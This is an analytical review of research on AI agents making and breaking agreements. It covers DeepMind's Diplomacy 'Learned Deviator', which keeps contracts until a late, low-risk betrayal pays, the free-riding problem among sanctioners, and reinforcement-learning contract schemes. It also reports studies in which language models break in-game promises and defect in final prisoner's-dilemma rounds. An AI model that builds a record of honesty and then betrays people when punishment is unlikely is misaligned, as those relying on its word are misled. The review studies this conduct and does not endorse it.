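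The equivalent in Diplomacy would be a deviator that could take Munich, leave the game and rejoin as a new player whom Germany had no reason to distrust. Neither Binary Negotiators nor Sanctioning Agents could defend against this. Gatta and colleagues examine a remedy that does not require recognising the offender later, in which an agent deposits a stake in advance and forfeits it for misconduct. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest dealing more expensive, and somebody still has to establish that the agent broke its word.

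## How a deviator adapts to punishment, and whether honesty lasts

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for any gain it finds, however small, so it soon turns Sanctioning Agents against it. Kramár and colleagues therefore built the Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the conditions for breaking one are good enough. They chose those conditions by testing different settings against Sanctioning Agents and comparing the win rates. The experiment can show whether punishment deters deviation, because this method would select a more cautious agent if caution won more games.

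### Two conditions for a breach

Defensive agents never sign another agreement with a player who has betrayed them, so a deviator can betray each of them only once and must choose when. The Learned Deviator makes this choice using two numbers, which it calculates from its value function and its samples of the other players' moves.

One is φ, the estimated immediate gain from deviating, which the Conditional Deviator also uses.

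The other, ψ, measures how much the agent has to fear from retaliation. Let *i* be the agent and *j* the strongest of the players with whom it has a contract that turn. If V_i and V_j are their chances of winning after the breach, then

ψ = min(V_j, 1 − V_i − V_j).

The second term in the brackets is the other five players' combined chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues give a reason for each term. A player's chance of winning and its ability to retaliate both depend closely on how many units it has and how well it has placed them, so the agent can betray its partners fairly safely if even the strongest has little chance of winning. Betraying a strong partner may also be fairly safe if that partner and the agent are the only two serious contenders, because the partner is already doing its best to hold the agent back and has little reason to change its play.

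The table shows three invented positions.

| Position after the breach | Agent's chance | Strongest partner's chance | Other five players' chance | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has contracts only with weak players | 60% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| The agent and one partner are far ahead | 50% | 47% | 3% | 3% |
| The game is open | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The two terms add up to 1 − V_i, so ψ is at most half of that. An agent with a 90% chance of winning has a ψ of at most 5%, whoever its partners are.

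The Learned Deviator has a threshold for each number, t_φ and t_ψ. It behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until the first turn on which φ is above t_φ and ψ is below t_ψ. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator, breaking any contract whenever doing so brings any gain.

In the earlier example, France could raise its chance of winning from 20% to 28% by taking Munich from Germany. With t_φ at 5 points and t_ψ at 10%, France would take Munich if that left Germany with a 6% chance of winning, but would keep the contract if Germany still had a 30% chance.

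The agent is a Conditional Deviator when t_φ is zero and t_ψ is above 50%. If t_φ is so high that no gain can exceed it, the agent never breaks a contract.

### Setting the thresholds

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by grid search, trying every combination of several values for each. For each combination and protocol, they had one Learned Deviator play more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. The agents drew half as many samples and half as many candidate actions as in the earlier experiments, so their play was probably somewhat weaker and the ratios are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

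The agent is "learned" only in the sense that the researchers searched for better values of two thresholds. Its neural networks stay frozen, and it doesn't change during or between games. It also doesn't predict that a betrayed partner will turn on it. Punishment affects its behavior only because, in the search, the agent lost more games with thresholds that provoked too much punishment.

These are the results for the best thresholds:

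| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over the Sanctioning Agents' win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |

A single Conditional Deviator won much less often than the six Sanctioning Agents it played against. The best thresholds for deviating remove this disadvantage by making the agent keep nearly all its contracts. This is good evidence of deterrence, although the researchers found those thresholds by search and the agent did not adapt on its own.

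The researchers tuned the deviator's thresholds only against Sanctioning Agents, so it is unclear how much of its restraint comes from the sanctioners' hostile moves and how much from losing future contracts, which Binary Negotiators also impose.

### A very small advantage

An advantage of 1.7% means that the deviator's win rate is 1.017 times a sanctioner's. With one deviator and six sanctioners, the deviator wins 14.49% of the games and each sanctioner wins 14.25%. The deviator's rate is 0.21 percentage points above an equal share of one seventh, or about one extra win in 480 games. Under Propose-Choose, the rates are 14.41% and 14.27%, which gives the deviator one extra win in about 820 games.

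Differences this small are hard to measure. If the deviator wins a share *p* of *n* games, the standard error of *p* is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.18 percentage points for 40,000 games and *p* near one seventh. The win-rate ratio, 6p/(1 − p), changes about eight times as fast as *p* there, so its standard error is about 1.4%, nearly as large as the advantage.

With 40,000 games per combination, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.1% to 4.5% for Mutual Proposal and from −1.8% to 3.8% for Propose-Choose, so both would include zero. Kramár and colleagues ran more than 40,000, which narrows the intervals, but they would have needed roughly 110,000 games for Mutual Proposal and 320,000 for Propose-Choose to exclude zero. Their chart marks the ends of each combination's 95% interval with two circles, blue if the deviator is ahead and red if it is behind. Unless they ran well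 over 40,000 games, the circle for the lower end should be red at the best thresholds.

Choosing the best of many combinations also exaggerates its advantage, because the winner was probably lucky. If ten combinations had no real advantage and their errors were independent, the best would still appear about 2.2% ahead on average. Playing new games with the chosen thresholds would remove this bias.

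There is still good reason to think the deviator has some advantage. A deviator that never deviates plays exactly as its six opponents do and wins one seventh of its games, so the best possible thresholds cannot do worse than that. They can do better if the agent sometimes reaches a position where breaking a contract wins the game at once, since nobody can punish it afterwards. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but it is small. Even with a 4.5% advantage, the deviator would win only 14.8% of its games, whereas a single Conditional Deviator among Baseline Negotiators wins 25% to 33%.

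### What the 53% figure measures

In games where it breaks a contract, the Learned Deviator wins more than half the time, nearly four times an equal share of wins. But it breaks contracts only when the gain is large and its victims can do little in response. By then it is mostly already doing well and would often have won anyway, so the high win rate shouldn't be credited to the breach.

The overall advantage makes it possible to estimate the effect of the breach itself. Until its first breach, the Learned Deviator plays exactly like an honest agent, so all of its 0.21-point gain must come from the games in which it breaks a contract:

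0.21 points = (share of games with a breach) × (53.1% − win rate if it had stayed honest).

Kramár and colleagues say there were few such games. The next table shows what the equation implies for three possible shares under Mutual Proposal, assuming the measured advantage is accurate.

| Share of games with a breach | Win rate if the agent had stayed honest | Gain from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42.7% | 10.4 points |
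| 5% | 48.9% | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 51.0% | 2.1 points |

In all three cases, the agent would have won more than 40% of these games without breaking an agreement. Breaking one at the chosen moment improves its chances, but most of the 53% win rate comes from the position it was already in.

### Why the breach comes late

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a breach brings one gain and then a loss in every later round. Suppose a breach raises the deviator's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and the victims' response lowers it by 0.2 points on every remaining turn. With 60 turns left, the deviator loses 12 points in total, more than it gained, but with 19 turns left it loses only 3.8. At these rates, the agent should wait to break an agreement until fewer than 25 turns remain.

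The gain from a breach, measured in chances of winning, is likely to be largest near the end of a game. A fourth supply centre helps a player with three but leaves it far from the 18 it needs to win, while a player with 17 needs only one more. By then the agent's partners may also have lost most of their units, so they can do less damage and have less to offer in future contracts.

The Learned Deviator breaks agreements on average 19 turns before the end of the game under Mutual Proposal and 17 under Propose-Choose. If each turn is one season, its victims have eight or nine years on the game's calendar to respond. Even a carefully timed breach is risky, since the agent fails to win nearly half of these games.

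The agent also does not know in advance which turn will be the last, so it has to get most of its information about the end from the board. A low ψ combined with a high φ tends to indicate that the game is nearly decided.

Only the deviator adapts, so cooperation does not unravel from the end backwards the way theory predicts for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Sanctioning Agents are as willing to sign a contract with a player who is about to win as they were on the first turn, provided they would gain if both sides kept it. If they foresaw the betrayal, they would refuse. The deviator would then do better to betray them shortly before they began refusing, which would give them a reason to refuse even earlier.

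A sanctioner could roughly estimate the risk of betrayal, because all these agents share the same networks. It could calculate φ and ψ from its partner's point of view and decline any contract that the partner would profit greatly from breaking. Kramár and colleagues did not test such an agent. It would be harder to betray but would also turn down some contracts that its partner would have kept.

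### Honesty or waiting

Kramár and colleagues conclude that the Learned Deviator makes communication in these games almost entirely truthful. This accurately describes how often the agent keeps its contracts, but we can infer less from it about what the agent would do in situations that seldom arise.

The percentage of contracts honoured is high partly because players sign so many. Under Propose-Choose, a player that signed one contract on each of 110 turns and broke one contract per game would still have honoured 99.1% of them. Most would have been easy to keep, since breaking them would have gained the player little or nothing. A more informative measure would count only the contracts that the agent could have gained substantially by breaking.

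The threat of punishment affects whether an agent breaks an agreement, as well as when. A Conditional Deviator breaks an agreement whenever it finds a gain in doing so, while a Learned Deviator with a high t_φ keeps its word throughout a game that offers only modest gains. Other players benefit from this restraint whatever its cause, but they cannot rely on it when the stakes are highest. They also cannot use the agent's record to predict a breach, because until its first one, a Learned Deviator acts exactly as a Baseline Negotiator would in its place.

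Human traitors are slightly easier to spot than the Learned Deviator. DeepMind's agents exchange only contracts, and the Learned Deviator proposes the same ones that an honest agent would. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 145,000 messages from 249 online Diplomacy games. They compared alliances that ended in betrayal with similar ones that lasted, using only messages sent while the two players were still helping each other. The future traitors were more positive than players in lasting alliances, and they wrote less about future plans than their victims did. A statistical model that used such cues identified the alliances that would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, against 52% for chance, though the victims had not seen the betrayal coming.

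Language models can also build a record of cooperation and then defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and told them how many rounds there would be. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. People typically cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time.

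Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for the Claude models, but adds that they may simply not be inclined to work backwards from the last round. Even their behaviour in the last round cannot fully distinguish a commitment to cooperation from a failure to calculate. There is no such doubt about the Learned Deviator, because we can inspect its rule, which is to wait for two conditions.

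A test of whether an agent would stay honest without the threat of punishment has to let the agent see that punishment is about to become impossible. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models exchanged messages and played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but their instructions gave only the current round number, not the total. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the last round. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction for players who know when the game will end. A correction withdrew the comparison because conditional cooperation can be rational for a player who expects the game to continue.

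Another approach is to vary the chance that the game will end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, the probability that Google's Gemini would cooperate again after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving. At 75%, Gemini defected unconditionally. Gemini responded to a shorter expected game much as the Learned Deviator's thresholds do, but OpenAI's model did not, at least between 10% and 25%.

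### A game that rewards late betrayal

These findings may tell us more about Diplomacy than about artificial agents, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge. They find it striking that their agent's strategy resembles one that people sometimes use, in which a player keeps promises until a crucial breach late in the game. They write that this may be because the game's design makes it profitable to break an agreement when the victim would find it hard to respond. If so, people and programs would arrive at the same strategy because it works in this game.

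They cite Niculae and colleagues for the human strategy, but the figures support it only loosely. Of the alliances that had lasted two seasons, 35% ended in hostility, compared with 23% of those that had lasted ten or more. These figures concern the age of the alliance, not the stage of the game, and suggest that old alliances are safer than new ones. Part of the difference is probably selection, because unreliable partners tend to drop out before the tenth season.

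Calhamer, who invented Diplomacy, recalls in *The Roots of Diplomacy* that the freedom to lie "came up almost incidentally", because it was realistic and by far the most workable rule. One of his starting points was a system of several great powers that would unite against any aggressor. Another was the card game Hearts, which he and his friends found best when everybody played against the current leader.

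That second feature may encourage late betrayal even more than the freedom to lie. A player close to victory should expect attacks from everyone else, even if it has been honest, so it has less to lose by breaking its word. The second term of ψ is based on the same reasoning.

The objection limits how far the timing of deviations applies in other settings. Two firms that trade with each other for decades have no equivalent of capturing the eighteenth supply centre, which ends all dealings and leaves one side with everything. But a large gain and a weak victim can also occur together outside Diplomacy. Firms might meet these conditions at other times, such as when a supplier is about to go bankrupt or a single order is unusually large.

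The researchers also wrote those two conditions into the agent, so their search could not have found a different kind of strategy, such as betraying one partner early and then keeping every agreement for the rest of the game. But the search could have settled on early breaches or on none, so the late timing is a real finding. The agent did not simply copy this timing from people. Its networks first learned from human games, but the researchers chose the thresholds by win rate.

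### Whether sanctioners would keep sanctioning

If the measured advantage is real, Sanctioning Agents fail the invasion test against a lone Learned Deviator, though only just.

The other threat comes from the sanctioners themselves. Kramár and colleagues point out that punishing others hurts a sanctioner more when many players break agreements, and that Sanctioning Agents free to learn might stop punishing or begin to break contracts too. After considering both possibilities in a supplementary analysis, they conclude that a population of sanctioners is only at a near-equilibrium, in which a player can gain slightly by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, an agent gains about 0.2 percentage points by switching to the tuned Learned Deviator.

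The repeated prisoner's dilemma, where punishing is in the punisher's own interest, can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium. In Diplomacy, punishing a deviator sets the punisher back and much of the benefit goes to others, so each victim has an incentive to leave the punishment to somebody else.

Suppose France has betrayed Germany, Italy and Austria-Hungary. As in the earlier example, each victim that punishes France loses 2 points and makes France lose 8, and the other five players share the 10 points equally. The table shows the total effect on Germany's chance of winning, assuming that the effects of each punishment add together.

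| | Neither of the other victims punishes | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany punishes | −2 points | 0 | +2 |
| Germany does not punish | 0 | +2 | +4 |

The victims of a broken agreement face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Germany is 2 points better off if it does not punish, whatever the others do. But if all three victims reason this way, each gains nothing, when each could have gained 2 points if all had punished.

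Germany can free-ride on other players' sanctions without trusting France again. If it behaves like a Binary Negotiator, it avoids most of the disadvantage of sanctioning and still benefits when others do it. An agent that learned only from winning and losing would therefore tend to reduce α, the weight it puts on harming a deviator, whenever it had to punish somebody.

If no agent breaks a contract, learning neither weakens nor maintains the willingness to punish. Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators then play identically, so Baseline Negotiators could become common by chance while the population looked as honest as before. A Conditional Deviator that later joined the population could betray them repeatedly.

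It is hard to say how quickly any of this would happen. An agent would need a very large number of games to notice a gain of 0.2 points from its own experience. It can lose much more by punishing a persistent deviator, and that loss can be easier to detect. Kramár and colleagues expect that a population of learning agents might gradually become less cooperative, and that preventing this might take more than sanctions within a single game.

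### Repeated games, reputation and courts

The paper's first suggestion is to have the same agents play many games against each other, so that a breach near the end of one game has consequences in the next. In the earlier results, a silent agent among six negotiators wins about 9.7% of its games under Mutual Proposal, 4.6 percentage points less than an equal share. An agent that nobody would sign contracts with should do about equally badly. If the Learned Deviator breaks a contract in 5% of its games, it gains about 4.2 points per breach, so excluding it from contracts for one further game would cancel the gain.

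Repeating the game could also make punishment worthwhile for the punisher. An agent that accepts a loss to retaliate may suffer fewer betrayals in later games, if the others remember what it did. But if all the agents know which game will be the last, the original problem returns in that game and may spread back to the earlier ones.

Trust and reputation systems would let agents learn from breaches they did not suffer themselves. Kramár and colleagues mention indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have treated others well, and tagging, in which agents use visible marks to decide whom to cooperate with. An agent gives up much less by refusing to deal with a known traitor than by attacking it, which weakens the incentive to free-ride. However, publishing the percentage of contracts each agent had kept would do little to expose the Learned Deviator, which would score 99.8%. A useful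 record would have to give more weight to the few occasions when the agent had a lot to gain by breaking its word.

The researchers' remaining suggestion is a judicial system that provides remedies for breach of contract. A court can match the penalty to the harm, and it could punish the traitor without the victim having to weaken its own position. Breaches of the contracts in these experiments would be easy to judge because they are always visible. Agreements negotiated in ordinary language would leave far more room for dispute. Calhamer predicted that a rule forcing players to honour their alliances would end up bringing the whole of contract law into the game, and said that some inventors of variants had already found this out.

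## Contracts and commitments in other reinforcement-learning agents, 2020 to 2025

Kramár and colleagues wrote the rules their Diplomacy agents follow when they sign, keep and break contracts, so their experiments cannot show what agents would do if they had to learn these things from wins and losses. Other researchers have used trial and error to train agents to make commitments, in games far simpler than Diplomacy. In most of this work, the agents learn which agreements to make but cannot break them.

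### Alliances among three players

Two years before the Diplomacy paper, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind studied learned agreements in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020). Two members of the team, Eccles and Bachrach, also co-wrote the Diplomacy paper. The 2020 paper looks at zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always a loss for others. Two players can often gain at a third's expense by working together, but each may do better still by breaking the bargain while its partner keeps it. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, and found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated games.

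They trained agents on an example called the Gifting game. Three players start with chips of their own colour, and must either give each chip to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins one point, and players who tie for the most share it. Suppose each player has a single chip and the third player, C, throws its chip away. These are the results for A and B:

| | B gives its chip to A | B throws its chip away |
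|---|---|---|
| **A gives its chip to B** | A gets ½, B gets ½ | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| **A throws its chip away** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets ⅓, B gets ⅓ |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more by throwing its chip away (1 instead of ½, or ⅓ instead of 0).

The first agents were independent learners, meaning that each improved its own policy and treated the other agents as part of its surroundings. They never learned to give, and their games ended in three-way draws. The researchers then let agents propose exchanges. If two players proposed the same exchange, the program blocked all their other actions, much as a Baseline Negotiator's program does. With these contracts, the agents learned to form alliances, and the games ended in two-way draws. Each ally scored ½ a point instead of ⅓, and the third player scored nothing.

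Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that the agents could break, which comes closest to testing whether learning agents keep their word. An agent that signed had six steps to comply and lost one point if it did not. The researchers sometimes forced agents to sign, which they called a "trembling hand", to give them experience of contracts they might otherwise have avoided. Agents with breakable contracts gave fewer chips than those with binding contracts, because they did not always comply.

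On the table's scale, the penalty should have been large enough to deter cheating, since cheating a partner who complies yields 1 − 1 = 0 and an honest exchange yields ½. The breaches therefore look more like incomplete learning than a profitable strategy.

### Contracts that move reward

Another approach leaves every action available but changes the rewards. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2022), agents agree in advance that if one of them takes a stated action, some of its reward will go to another. The transfer is automatic and agents cannot avoid it, so the paper has no concept of "breaking" a contract.

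The paper's small example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector pays a fine of 1.5 units. If the fine goes to the other player, the payoffs used earlier for this game (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects) change as follows:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

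When only A defects, the fine cuts A's score from 3 points to 1.5 and raises B's from 0 to 1.5. When both defect, the two fines cancel out. If B cooperates, A does better by defecting without the fine (3 against 2) but by cooperating with it (2 against 1.5). If B defects, A also does better by defecting without the fine (1 against 0) and by cooperating with it (1.5 against 1). Any fine above one point has this effect, because a player gains one point by defecting. The fine works even if the players never meet again and remember nothing about each other.

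One agent proposes the contract and the others accept or reject it, so in theory the proposer takes the whole gain. In this game, A and B each get 1 point without a contract and can get 4 between them with one. As the proposer, A can demand an extra payment of nearly 1 point from B for agreeing to cooperate, which leaves A with almost 3 points and B with barely more than the 1 it would get by refusing. Nash's bargaining solution, which the Diplomacy agents use to rank deals, would give them 2 each.

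Haupt and colleagues proved that if agents can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent would want to change its plan at any point in the game, including points that the game never reaches. The result requires that a contract can detect when an agent departs from the agreed behaviour. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), adds that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward even when agents cannot observe everything.

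The agents still have to learn which contracts are worth signing, and an agent that has never played under a contract has little idea of its value. To help them explore, the researchers used a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which borrows from techniques for training one agent on several goals. They tested contracts in three larger environments, with 2, 4 and 8 agents:

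- In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so agents that pick too many ruin the orchard for everybody.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, but the cleaner earns nothing for the work.
- In Emergency Merge, drivers lose time if they let an emergency vehicle go ahead of them.

Agents with contracts earned a higher total reward than agents without them, except in Harvest with two agents. Two agents may not deplete the apples enough for a contract to make much difference. The 2022 paper shows the totals only in bar charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size.

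Contracts of this kind can be laborious to write. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent may have to specify what it would agree to for every combination of actions in every situation, whether the contract dictates actions or attaches payments to them. They instead propose a single agreement, made before play begins, in which each player promises the others a share of all its future rewards.

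Suppose each of the two players in the prisoner's dilemma keeps a share *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the other. A player that cooperates loses one point, of which it would have kept *s*, and the other player gains two points, of which 2(1 − *s*) come back. Cooperating leaves a player better off if 2(1 − *s*) > *s*, so each player has to give away more than a third of its reward. In Willis and colleagues' version, the other player gains three points instead of two, and giving away more than a quarter is enough. Such an agreement doesn't require anyone to monitor particular actions, but someone has to measure each player's total reward and collect the share.

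### Learning to commit voluntarily

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, returned to contracts about actions. Their agents learn both what to propose and what to accept. Each turn has three stages:

1. Every agent announces an action that it proposes to take.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and either commits to the combined plan or declines.
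3. If all of them have committed, the environment carries out the plan. If even one has declined, they all act freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this protocol makes cooperation an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Suppose both players propose to cooperate, commit only to plans in which the other cooperates, and defect if there is no agreement. Each then gets 2. If one player instead proposes to defect, the other refuses to commit, and the first gets at most 1. A player who declines the joint plan also gets at most 1. No player can commit and then defect, because the environment carries out the plan. However, both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, so learning agents might settle on defection and never discover the better outcome.

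Zhu and colleagues give each agent one policy for proposing, one for committing and one for acting without an agreement. They train all three with policy gradients, a method that repeatedly adjusts a network slightly in the direction that increases the agent's expected reward. Their method, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), also accounts for how changing one agent's proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit.

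Let *p* be the probability that everyone commits, Q(m) the value of the proposed plan to an agent, and Q(a) the value to it of everyone acting freely. The agent can expect

p × Q(m) + (1 − p) × Q(a).

If a different proposal raised *p* by 0.1 without changing either value, it would be worth 0.1 × [Q(m) − Q(a)] more. If the plan is worth 2 and free action is worth 1, the gain is 0.1 points. DCL calculates this effect from the other agents' commitment policies, whereas an independent learner can detect it only through changes in its own rewards. In one version of DCL, the agents can access each other's networks during training, while in the other, each agent must estimate the others' policies.

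A further option penalises proposals that would make any agent worse off than acting freely. For each agent *j*, the training objective includes

λ × min(0, Q_j(m) − Q_j(a)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A proposes to defect while B proposes to cooperate, the plan gives B 0 instead of 1, and the penalty is λ. Mutual cooperation incurs none. This steers agents towards plans that others will accept, but it is an addition by the researchers and not part of what the agents earn in the game.

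### What the committing agents learned

In the prisoner's dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it with a probability close to 1. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so they had learned to use the guarantee without becoming more cooperative in general. They also learned to accept plans in which they would defect while the other player cooperated, so they would exploit a partner who proposed one.

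Independent learners and agents trained with MOCA both ended up defecting. The fine of 1.5 units shows that a suitable contract exists for this game, so the difficulty was finding it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of a carefully chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules. They developed a rival method and may not have gotten the best performance from MOCA, but their result shows that agents can fail to learn a theoretically available outcome.

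The next environment was a row of four cells with an agent starting at each end, and each game lasted 16 steps. An agent that moves one cell towards the other's starting point gains 1 point per step, and the other agent loses 2. If both stay where they started, they get 0, and if they swap ends, each loses 3 points per step. DCL agents learned to stay where they started, while agents trained by other methods did not settle on cooperation.

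A third game had no single-turn agreement that could benefit both players. If only one player yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. Two players who take turns yielding each gain one point every two rounds. Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, and the agents learned to take turns. The Diplomacy agents cannot make such an exchange in one contract, because each contract covers only the coming turn.

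Zhu and colleagues also tested larger groups, in a public goods game. Each agent can contribute to a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5. The reported totals fit a game in which a full contribution is one point and everyone receives an equal share of the pool. Each contributor then adds half a point to the group's total, which makes it possible to estimate from the totals how many agents contributed:

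| Agents | Plans that everyone accepted | Total reward | Highest possible total | Estimated contributors | Fewest contributors for everyone to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well, since agents accept over 99% of plans in groups of every size. However, the total reward falls from nearly 100% of the maximum with two or three agents to 80% with five and 73% with ten. The larger groups seem to agree on plans that let some members contribute nothing.

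With ten agents and seven contributors, each contributor receives 1.05 points for every point it contributes, so it gains slightly by accepting, while the other three receive 1.05 points without contributing. With six contributors, each would get back only 0.9 and should decline. In every group, the estimated number of contributors is close to the minimum at which contributing is worthwhile. A guaranteed agreement prevents agents from breaking the plan, but they can still negotiate a plan that exempts them from contributing. Training took 32 hours with ten agents and 4 hours with two.

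### Guarantees compared with sanctions

The next table compares these arrangements with the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy, which have to punish a breach themselves.

| | Who enforces the agreement | What must be observable | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contracts in the Gifting game | The game program, which blocks other actions | Which proposals match | None |
| Formal contracts | The game program, which transfers reward | Whether the stated action occurred | None |
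| Voluntary commitments | The game program, which carries out the plan | All proposals and decisions to commit | None |
| Sanctioning Agents | The player whose contract was broken | Whether the partner's action was allowed | Part of its own chance of winning |

The game program loses nothing by enforcing a contract because it is not competing with anyone. This removes the free-rider problem among the victims of a Diplomacy betrayal. Under a formal contract, the injured player can even gain, as in the example above, where it receives 1.5 points from a defector. Outside a simulation, though, a court or payment system costs money to run, and these experiments do not charge the agents for that.

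A formal contract and a Sanctioning Agent both depend on detecting violations, so an agent that takes a forbidden action unseen avoids both the fine and the retaliation. Blocking actions in advance avoids this problem, but the program that blocks them needs control over every agent that signs. A company could arrange this for its own agents, but it would be much harder for competitors' agents.

All three methods rely on someone or something to guarantee the contract or the payment. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) discuss a case with no such guarantor. Their simulation, RICE-N, models regions that negotiate over climate policy and trade. If a region agrees to a minimum rate of emissions cuts, for example 20%, the basic version of the program can remove every lower rate from the region's options. Zhang and colleagues call such binding agreements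 less realistic, since no central authority can hold countries to their promises. They suggest instead letting regions see who has complied, so that they can learn to punish violations or keep reputation scores. This alternative brings back the costs and the temptation to free-ride that make sanctioning only nearly stable in Diplomacy.

Willis and colleagues list possible ways to guarantee that contracts are kept. Courts can enforce contracts between people or companies. Smart contracts, programs that usually run on a blockchain, can pay automatically when a condition is met, and best suit financial services and supply chains. Agents might also submit programs to act for them, and each side's program could inspect or simulate the other's before agreeing to anything. Germany could then have read the Conditional Deviator's rule before moving its army out of Munich, if it could be sure that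 France would run the program France had shown.

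## Promises and enforcement among language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

DeepMind's agents could exchange only formal contracts, but Meta's Cicero, which appeared two weeks before the DeepMind study, in November 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match them. Meta's researchers wanted every message to be true when Cicero sent it, but Cicero kept revising its plans during the conversation, and nothing obliged it to carry out an earlier one. It could promise support, find a better move a few minutes later, and attack. A Conditional Deviator likewise decides whether to comply only after signing. Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England protection there.

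Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models, which were not designed to match their messages to their moves. These tests show how often the models break promises when nothing enforces them, and which kinds of enforcement work.

### Broken promises in Press Diplomacy

Cicero needed long training on human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play Press Diplomacy without such training. The software describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and carries messages between the players. In the standard test, the model under study plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The players exchange three rounds of messages before each move, and play stops after the game year 1925.

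The researchers examined eight games for each of four models to see how often France kept its word. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out the promise it was most confident about, and sorted it into one of four types. Another copy compared that promise with France's next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises of each type that France broke.

| Model playing France | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
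|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks nearly twice as often as Gemini did, but this explains little of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

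Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise to attack or support requires a correct order. The researchers counted a failure to act as a breach. With basic instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Holding keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack, whatever the model intended.

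Some of the broken support promises are probably mistakes. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) add in an appendix to the preprint that models seldom ordered support and often got the order wrong when they did. DeepMind's agents never made such errors. The breach rate of 35% to 51% therefore mixes deliberate betrayal with error, and comparing it with the 99.8% of contracts that the Learned Deviator kept would be unfair.

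The judging adds more uncertainty. On a sample of 50 messages, three versions of the judge agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0.5 with 84% agreement implies that the judges would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. All three judges were GPT-4o at different levels of randomness, so they may have shared misreadings.

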